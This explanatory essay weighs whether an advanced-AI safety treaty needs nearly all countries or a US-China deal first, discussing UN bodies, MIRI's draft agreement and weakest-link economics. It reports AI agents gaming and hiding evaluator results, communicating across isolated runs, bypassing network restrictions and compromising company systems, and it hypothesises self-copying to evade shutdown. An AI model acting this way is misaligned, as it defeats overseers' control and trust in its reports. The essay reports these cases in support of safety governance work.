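# Why a safety treaty on advanced AI might need most countries, not only the United States and China

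## What a safety treaty would do, and who takes part in AI diplomacy today

A safety treaty on advanced AI would be a binding agreement between states that limits dangerous development or use of the technology and includes a way to check that they comply. As of early October 2026, no treaty limiting the most capable AI systems appears to be in force. Discussion of one usually begins with the United States and China because they have most of the capacity to build such systems. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies in the two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports these figures from a United Nations scientific panel.

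If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits and kept to them, those limits would cover about nine tenths of that computing power and nearly all frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. But a treaty creates duties only for its parties, the states that have accepted it in law, so a two-party deal would place none on the other 191 members of the United Nations. A laboratory in one of them could train a model above the agreed limit if it could get the chips. A criminal there could misuse a model already published on the internet, and no treaty would oblige the local authorities to act. Those 191 governments would also have no right under the deal to learn of an accident in an American or Chinese data centre, even one that damaged their own networks.

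People disagree about how much these gaps matter. Some conclude that a treaty needs almost every state to join, whether or not it builds advanced AI. Others would start with a deal between the United States and China, or with a coalition that leaves both out, and some would not rely on a universal treaty at all.

### The two dangers

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group might follow a model's instructions to make a dangerous virus and then release it in a city.

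Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. For example, a software agent might copy itself to rented servers in several countries and keep running after its developer has tried to shut it down. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a slightly broader definition, based on reliability, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system".

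A smaller event in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence of the second danger. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. According to the summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps. People did stop the activity, so it fell short of the loss of control that a treaty would aim to prevent. The panel's first lesson was that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training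 methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The difference between these two dangers matters for the design of a treaty. Rules against loss of control have to reach the organisations, currently few, that train and run the most capable systems. Rules against misuse also have to reach the people who use models or pass them on, who may live anywhere.

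### What a treaty might contain

Governments have no agreed draft, but existing practice in AI and in other fields suggests four kinds of provision.

- Limits on training. Developers measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A treaty could forbid runs above a set total, or allow them only with permission.
- Required safeguards and tests. Developers would have to show before release that a model refuses to help with weapons, for instance, or that thieves could not easily copy it. In the United States such scrutiny is voluntary. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers grant the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and it expressly rules out any licensing requirement, as described by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China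 divide*. A treaty could turn that offer into a duty.
- Incident reports. The nuclear field has a precedent in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which a state must immediately notify others of an accident that may affect their radiological safety. The UN panel's brief gives a reason for something similar in AI: no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.
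- Inspections. These belong to verification, the means by which parties check that others keep a treaty. Inspectors might visit data centres or examine the records of a training run, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also proposes joint emergency action. Once states had identified a potentially catastrophic risk, they would together suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or halt a dangerous deployment. Chinese institutions led the writing of the document, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was one of its two co-leads.

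Such duties would fall unevenly. A country without large data centres would have to do almost nothing to comply with a limit on training. Every party would have some work to do under a duty to report incidents or act against misuse, and a poor country may find that work expensive.

### Signing, ratifying and entry into force

A government can support a treaty for years before the treaty binds it. By signing, a state endorses the text and takes on a limited obligation, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state later accepts the treaty in full by ratifying it. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, a legal review or new domestic laws, and is complete when the government deposits a formal document. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force,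 usually after a set number or kind of states have ratified. Negotiators choose that condition when they write the text. A low number lets the treaty take effect quickly with few parties, while a high number, or a rule that certain states must join, lets a few governments delay it for everyone else.

The only binding international treaty on AI so far shows how slow these steps can be. The Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Non-European states may join, and the first signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union, according to Irish Tech News. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that 16 countries and the European Union had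 signed after one year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania have signed since then, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). At least 19 countries and the European Union have therefore signed, but China has not.

Ratification has gone much more slowly. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In September 2026 the EU was still the only one to have ratified, and the convention was not in force, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least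 three of them from member states.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio summarises, describes the convention as "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, but so far it has mostly served to signal a position. A government that signs gains some reputation at once without immediately having to rewrite its own rules. Domestic procedure explains part of the delay. Governments may also hesitate because entry into force would set up the work of the Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of the states that have joined. The Conference would interpret the convention, monitor how states carry it out and, over time, shape what others expect of them, though it could not punish anyone.

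Even in force, the convention would serve a different purpose from a safety treaty. It aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not limit how large or capable a model may be. It offers mixed evidence about the prospects for a safety treaty. Governments on several continents, including the leading AI power, were willing to sign a binding text on AI, but two years later none of those national governments appeared to have ratified it.

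### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created two bodies on AI in a resolution on 26 August 2025. One supplies evidence and the other gives governments a place to talk, but neither can bind states.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries. The General Assembly appointed them, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Their mandate is to report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. *AI explained*, published by the UN's information service for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies when they presented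 the panel's first report in July 2026, saying, according to Tanner and colleagues, that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

The panel showed the same restraint in its brief of 21 September 2026 on the loss of human control, which draws on the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. It observed that AI failures can cross company and national borders, and suggested that safety may now concern the collective security of states and not just the way companies are run. It presented the ways aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems as options, but did not recommend a treaty or say which states should join one. People on several sides of the argument can therefore cite the brief as evidence of a danger, but not as support for any particular remedy.

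The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights with human oversight.

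Six months of consultation before the session brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that it may be hard to bring most countries into a safety treaty. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a later expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

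In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for common rules on testing, risk measurement and legal responsibility, because with them "safety travels with the technology" (quoted in Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). On 21 September 2026 he urged member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The same day, he welcomed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an initiative of the leaders of Finland and Norway. A Secretary-General can propose such an institution but cannot impose obligations on states, and as of early October the UN does not appear to have decided to open treaty negotiations.

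### The summits and the smaller groups

Before the UN bodies existed, governments discussed the dangers of advanced AI mostly at a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The World Internet Conference classes the results of the first three as voluntary. They include the Bletchley Declaration, a ministerial statement from Seoul, a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments for companies and a Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A government that attends a summit joins no treaty, and it breaks no law if it later ignores a declaration. Companies also break no law if they ignore the voluntary accord that six American technology firms signed at the White House in September 2026.

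Other groups are smaller or have other purposes. Government AI safety institutes from several countries test models together, but only a limited number of states are experimenting with common procedures for the most sensitive risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project provisionally based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026.

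### Countries outside the existing initiatives

Of the 193 UN member states, only 7 have taken part in all seven of the major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 have taken part in none, most of them in the Global South. The World Internet Conference reports these figures and credits them to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an earlier UN advisory body. It does not name the seven initiatives alongside the figures, so they are better used to show how narrow participation was than to judge any particular forum. A second count in the same document covers 40 countries, 6 of which had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

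Neither count separates governments that stayed away from governments that nobody invited. This matters for a treaty because a country that refused to take part may need an incentive, while one that was never asked may need little more than an invitation and some help. The World Internet Conference also favours a framework centred on the United Nations, and a long list of absent countries supports that case. Both counts also predate the Geneva session, where all 193 states had a place.

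The UN panel found that most countries "lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable 'frontier' models" or to take part meaningfully in governing them, as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The government of such a country could have a seat at the talks and ratify a safety treaty, but still be unable to judge for itself whether the United States or China was complying.

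## The case that nearly every country must be bound

People who want almost every state to join a safety treaty usually reason in four steps:

1. Some harms from advanced AI cross borders.
2. The means to cause those harms will spread beyond the United States and China.
3. Nobody can reliably keep those means from states that stay outside the treaty.
4. The treaty must therefore bind nearly all states.

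Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the scale of training, and both comply. A company that wants to train a larger model moves to a third country, buys chips there through a dealer and trains the model. The model escapes its operators' control and damages hospitals and power networks on other continents. The two powers failed to stop the chip sale, and their treaty could not require the third country to stop the company because that country had not joined.

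The argument needs all three premises. If the damage always stayed in the country where it began, other countries could leave each government to deal with its own mistakes. If only American and Chinese organisations could ever build dangerous systems, a treaty between those two countries would be enough. If the parties could cut all other countries off from advanced chips, those countries would pose little danger, whatever their laws allowed.

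Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the means could spread beyond two countries without reaching nearly all of them. If the means reached Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea and went no further, a two-party deal would fail but a treaty with seven parties could succeed. Supporters need a further reason to bind almost all 193 countries. They may expect dangerous capabilities to become cheap enough for people in almost any country to use, or think that nobody can predict where the danger will come from, or that developers will move to whichever country has no rules. They also have to assume that governments can control what people on their territory do, since otherwise binding a government would achieve little.

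### Victims and sources

Supporters of a universal treaty often say that AI safety concerns every country, which is true in two senses. AI developed elsewhere could harm a country's people, so that country may need a voice in the treaty. The harm could also start in that country, in which case the treaty may need to bind it.

Suppose no organisation in Fiji could train a frontier model in the next 20 years. A pathogen designed with AI and released on another continent could still kill many Fijians. The Fijian government would have good reason to demand prompt warnings, independent evidence about the risks and some say in how much risk the leading countries may take. But a limit on training in Fiji would protect nobody, so Fijians would need limits on the countries where the dangerous work happens.

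So cross-border harm supports Fiji's claim to a voice, but it does not show that the treaty must bind Fiji. The case for binding a country depends on the other two premises: that people there could acquire the means to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody outside the country could reliably prevent it.

Countries usually have to be bound by a treaty to have a say in it, because most treaties give votes only to their parties. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does allow the parties to grant some rights to other states, so the United States and China could promise every country immediate notice of a serious accident. That would still give those countries much less say than a vote on the treaty's limits.

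The case for near-universal participation is easier to make for catastrophic misuse than for loss of control. Misuse could originate in almost any country if a dangerous model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters. Loss of control has few possible sources, because so few organisations train or run the most capable systems.

A country could be a source of danger even if nobody in it wants to build or misuse advanced AI, because people elsewhere could get computing power through it. A dealer there might re-export chips, or a data centre might rent computing power to foreign customers without asking who they are.

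### What proposals say about membership

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, until people know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), says a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise less cautious developers would carry on. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough judgements from late 2025,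 and they add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the most advanced current AI to superintelligence.

Their reasoning can be put as a formula. If a developer in country *i* would need a time *t<sub>i</sub>* to catch up with the point where the others stopped, then the halt buys

delay = the smallest *t<sub>i</sub>* among all countries outside it.

Binding a country lengthens the delay only if that country would otherwise have been the first to catch up. The number of countries that must be bound therefore depends on how long the halt has to last. On MIRI's figures, the United States and China could secure a delay of about two years by themselves. But Scher and colleagues think governments might need decades, and in that time many more countries could catch up.

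They claim that a halt must extend to all countries, but this does not quite mean that all countries must join. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing economic sanctions where those offers fail. They also think that such a coalition could suppress AI development in countries that refused. If they are right, the treaty could succeed without binding every country, though the halt would still have to extend to those that stayed out.

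*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes superintelligence "anywhere on earth" as a threat to all parties. It would allow only parties to own or run the AI chips that need international supervision, and by default it would bar sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. As a last resort, a party could sabotage or destroy the hardware of any state, party or not, that seemed about to build superintelligence. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips during that time.

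The drafters justify their strictness by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. Most other countries never did, so the treaty may still have done a great deal of good. The drafters think a treaty with a similar record would be useless for superintelligence, because they consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

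The draft from If Anyone Builds It also gives a say to countries that AI might harm. Every party would have one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. A 15-member council would approve inspections. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members, spread fairly across regions. A small country without an AI industry could therefore vote on policy and stand for the council, but only if it joined.

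An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, has much weaker membership terms. It would ban systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. The preamble urges all states to cooperate, and any state may join. But the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, even if neither of the first two parties had advanced AI. Iceland and Kenya, for example, could bring it into force without affecting any frontier developer.

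Such a low threshold is useful mainly if more states then join, but Miotti's draft gives them little reason to. It has no article on how to treat states that stay out, and it includes a promise to share the benefits of safe AI globally, so a country could hope to receive those benefits without joining.

Like supporters of a universal treaty, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) start from the premise that harms from AI cannot be contained within one country's borders, but the treaty they propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would need far fewer members. Public AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause development if an institute found the risk unacceptable. The parties "would need to include the US and China", and the paper names no other country as essential.

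Scholefield and colleagues hope that other countries would follow the United States and China. They discuss a proposal by Robert Trager, a governance researcher, and others for an international body that would certify whether countries meet safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues argue that if the United States and China adopted a similar scheme, other countries would have a powerful incentive to sign. The treaty could then begin without wide membership and bring it about later.

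Governments have made more general statements. On 22 September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained why his country had supported the previous day's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. "Because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation," he wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He added that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries. By then the European Union and 20 countries, including Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the call, but the United States and China had not.

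Wong argued that more countries should cooperate because risks cross borders, but he did not claim that a treaty would fail unless nearly all countries joined. The declaration asks UN members to explore the kind of institution that Guterres had also urged. It also asks that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations of AI, which would help countries that AI might harm, whether or not they could ever be a source of the risk.

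### Weakest-link goods

The strongest theoretical support for near-universal participation comes from the economics of public goods. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. For *n* countries, let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the quality of country *i*'s safeguards on a scale from 0 to 10.

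- In a weakest-link good, the least careful contributor sets the level for everyone: protection = min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x<sub>n</sub>*).
- In a total-effort good, every contribution adds to the rest: protection = *x*<sub>1</sub> + ... + *x<sub>n</sub>*.
- In a best-effort good, only the largest contribution counts: protection = max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x<sub>n</sub>*).

Suppose three countries have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 2. If protection is a weakest-link good, all three have a protection level of 2, and the country at 9 gains nothing by improving to 10. If the country at 2 improves to 5, the level rises to 5 for all three.

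In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett applies these distinctions to international problems. Disease eradication is the standard weakest-link case, because a disease such as polio can survive in one country and spread again from there. The climate depends on all countries' total effort. A review of the book observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect climate change significantly, whereas the world cannot eradicate polio unless every country takes part. One country or a small group can supply a best-effort good, such as the knowledge of how to make a vaccine.

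A reliable method for keeping AI systems under human control would be a best-effort good, because one laboratory could find it and give it to everyone without a universal treaty. But preventing anyone from building an uncontrollable system is much closer to a weakest-link good, because a single failure could defeat the whole effort.

Even there, the comparison with polio has limits. People in any country can carry polio, so every country has to act. But a country with no large data centres, and no prospect of getting any, already gives full protection against a dangerous training run. Its *x* in the formula is 10, so it will never be the weakest link for that risk. It might still be the weakest link for misuse, if someone there could run a dangerous open-weight model on rented computers.

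Hirshleifer also described cases between weakest link and total effort. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is now the smallest contribution, *x*<sub>2</sub> the next smallest and so on, protection is

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>*,

where each *w* is the weight that a contribution carries. If every weight is 1, only the total matters. If *w*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and the others are 0, only the weakest contribution matters. With weights that fall gradually, the least careful country matters most but the others still make a difference. Protection against an AI-assisted pandemic probably belongs in this middle range. Lax policing in one country might let an attack begin, but disease surveillance and stocks of vaccine elsewhere could reduce the number of deaths.

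The theory is somewhat encouraging because countries gain less from free riding, or leaving others to provide a public good, when the good is a weakest-link one. A country that relaxes its safeguards can lower its own protection, and no other country can make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where people contributed in turn. The results strongly supported its prediction that free riding is least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-effort ones. But in such experiments the researchers fix what each player stands to gain or lose. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and one that thinks the danger is small has little reason to adopt safeguards, however countries' efforts combine.

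Barrett himself writes, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that a treaty "may be inappropriate" for weakest-link goods "because universal participation is required". A treaty that fails unless everyone joins gives every government a veto. No world government exists to make a state join, so the treaty has to give each state its own reason to take part. In a small group, threats can supply that reason. If Canada and the United States each agree to clean up the Great Lakes only as long as the other does, both have good reason to comply. With many countries, withdrawing cooperation to punish one defector also hurts all the others, so the defector may doubt that the other countries would carry out the threat.

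Barrett describes a way to bind more countries quickly. Most treaties bind a state only after it agrees to join, but the health regulations that World Health Organization members adopt bind every member that does not explicitly refuse them. A similar rule for AI would avoid some of the wait for ratifications that has delayed the Council of Europe's convention, although a government could still opt out.

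The same regulations show that wide membership can achieve little if the duties are too narrow. They bound China when the respiratory disease SARS broke out there, but they required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities therefore did not break the regulations by keeping the outbreak secret, and SARS spread around the world within weeks. Governments later revised the regulations, and Barrett considered the new version much improved but still inadequate.

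A country may also accept a treaty's duties but be unable to carry them out. The review of *Why Cooperate?* notes that failed states can be the weak links in international efforts, which gives every other country a reason to support their development and stability. A signature on an AI treaty from a government that cannot police its own territory does little to reduce the risk that dangerous AI will be developed there.

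### How much risk do the remaining countries add?

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on which countries stay outside the treaty. The numbers that follow are invented, not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose that the United States and China keep a treaty perfectly and cause no catastrophe. Each of the other 191 UN members has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of being the source of one, and joining the treaty cuts its chance to zero. Suppose too that the chances are independent, so that a catastrophe from one country makes one from another neither more nor less likely. If none of the 191 joins, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

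1 − 0.999<sup>191</sup> ≈ 17 per cent.

If 178 of them join and 13 stay outside, the yearly risk falls to

1 − 0.999<sup>13</sup> ≈ 1.3 per cent.

Over ten years, these figures grow to about 85 per cent and 12 per cent. A tiny chance in each country can add up to a large risk for the world, which seems to strongly support near-universal participation.

But in the example, Tuvalu is as likely a source as Japan. Suppose instead that 15 capable countries each have a yearly chance of 1 per cent and the other 176 each have a chance of 0.001 per cent. If none of the 191 joins, the total risk is about 14 per cent, close to the earlier figure. Nearly all of that risk now comes from the 15 capable countries, so it matters greatly which countries join.

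| Invented case | States outside the treaty | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, none of the 191 joins | 191 | 17% |
| Equal chances, 178 join | 13 | 1.3% |
| Unequal chances, none of the 191 joins | 191 | 14% |
| Unequal chances, only the 15 capable states join | 176 | 0.2% |
| Unequal chances, all except the 15 capable states join | 15 | 14% |

Counting the United States and China, the treaty that includes the 15 removes nearly all the risk with 17 parties, while the treaty that leaves out the 15 removes almost none with 178. Covering the countries where a catastrophe could begin therefore matters more than the number of parties.

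If country *i* has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)...(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*). When the chances are small, this is close to their sum, so each country adds roughly its own chance to the total. The risk is therefore more like a total-effort problem than a strict weakest-link one. The weakest-link model fits better if almost any capable country outside the treaty would eventually cause a catastrophe, which is close to what the MIRI researchers fear over decades.

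These figures assume that each country's risk is independent. In reality the risks would be linked, because one dangerous open-weight model could raise the risk in many countries at once. In the extreme case, a single event with a 0.1 per cent chance would start catastrophes in all 191 countries. The total risk would then be only 0.1 per cent, but it would stay that high if even one country remained outside the treaty. Links between countries therefore lower the total risk in this example but make the last few countries outside the treaty more important.

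The example also assumes that parties comply perfectly. If the treaty cut the chance in each of the 15 capable countries from 1 per cent to only 0.1 per cent, the yearly risk would be about 1.7 per cent, and most of it would come from those 15 parties. Better inspections in those countries would then reduce the risk more than 176 further ratifications would.

A treaty could also push dangerous work elsewhere. If developers left the 15 capable countries and raised the yearly chance in each of the other 176 from 0.001 to 0.05 per cent, the combined yearly risk from those 176 would be about 8 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. If a treaty began with the capable countries, its members would need a way to detect such moves and to bring in other countries before they became serious sources of risk.

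## The case for a deal between the United States and China first

Many people who want limits on AI to reach nearly every country would still start with a deal between the United States and China. They think rivalry between the two is the main reason neither holds its developers back, so only a deal between them can change what either does. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A treaty signed by Brazil and Norway is unlikely to persuade a president who believes that to stop American companies. He might stop them if China agreed to stop its own and he could check that it had.

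A deal between the United States and China would also cover most of the dangerous work at once, since they have about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A treaty among 100 other countries that included neither of them would leave out nearly all frontier development.

Two governments need to satisfy only each other when they write rules and check compliance. Under the American-Soviet treaties on intermediate-range missiles (INF) and strategic nuclear arms (START), each side verified the other's compliance directly. The United States and China already watch each other through their intelligence services, and could build on that to check compliance with an AI treaty. They could also change the rules quickly as the technology changed, without waiting for 190 other governments to agree.

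Two governments would probably agree sooner than 193, but their negotiations might still be slow. Scher and colleagues note that the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and a nine-year negotiation over AI could easily end too late.

Once the United States and China had agreed, they could press other countries to follow. While they compete, each has a reason to court any country that the other threatens. After a deal, a government that refused both would struggle to find another supplier of advanced AI, or another great power to protect it from sanctions.

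### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

The most detailed version of this plan is the MIRI researchers' draft agreement. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve short-notice inspections (called challenge inspections) and appoint a Director-General. It could make new decisions only by consensus, so either government could block them. It could also invite other parties to join its debates and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

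The Director-General would run a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, inspect data centres and propose changes to the technical rules. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions. Only Council members would fund the regular budget, so a poor country could join without paying towards it.

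The rules on training depend on how many operations a run uses:

- Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers could train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the government concerned would have to report the run in advance and give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.
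- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, parties would forbid training, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The ban would begin at a tenth of a scale that companies first passed in 2023. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep making models of a given scale more capable.

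Inspectors cannot check a training run in a building they do not know about, so the draft also covers hardware. Parties would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

The two sets of limits fit together only roughly. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If 16 of them run at half their capacity, the time they need to reach the ban is

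10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about four years.

They would reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in about 15 days. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that its owner should have reported, but a forbidden run would take it years.

That protection would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same degree of control, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about five H100s after one year, clusters of two after two years, and single chips by the third year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. The researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work,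 few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The restriction on research is the most intrusive part of the proposal, and probably the hardest to verify, because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

### How other countries would come in

MIRI describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later. Those nations would accept the same limits on training, chips and research, but the Council would initially, "and perhaps ultimately", consist of the United States and China. Only the Council could approve amendments. Scher and colleagues allow for more Council members, such as other permanent members of the UN Security Council or states with particular influence over AI development.

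Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult, so it would need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues point to its position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

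Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If parties had credible evidence that a state or company was trying to build superintelligence, they could restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse visas or take the matter to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. No party would have to take part in these measures, but all would have to help with reasonable ones or at least not obstruct them. The Council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. Since the United States and China would be the states most able to attack, they might be reviewing their own conduct.

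The MIRI researchers agree with supporters of a universal treaty that the limits should apply everywhere. They differ on who should move first and who should decide. In the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, every party would vote in a conference that sets overall policy. Under the MIRI draft, a country that joined later would have duties but no vote unless the Council admitted it.

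### How the American lead affects willingness to sign

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how an agreement should end, Finke (2026) writes that the incentives of governments entering such an agreement "may depend sensitively" on the gap between the leading country and the next one. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. The paper's assumption that incentives depend on this gap is plausible, but it is brief and untested.

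If the United States were only one month ahead of China, it could not pause alone for long without losing its lead, and it would give up little by accepting equal limits. With a three-year lead, it could pause for a long time without China's agreement, and would give up far more under equal limits. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. China might also hesitate if it were far behind, because the United States could keep using better models that already existed, though China would have more to fear from letting the United States continue.

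A wide gap therefore seems likely to make the leader less willing to sign, and it could make the follower either more or less willing. If the gap is narrow, a short period of secret training could put either country ahead, so each would want very thorough inspections before it trusted the other.

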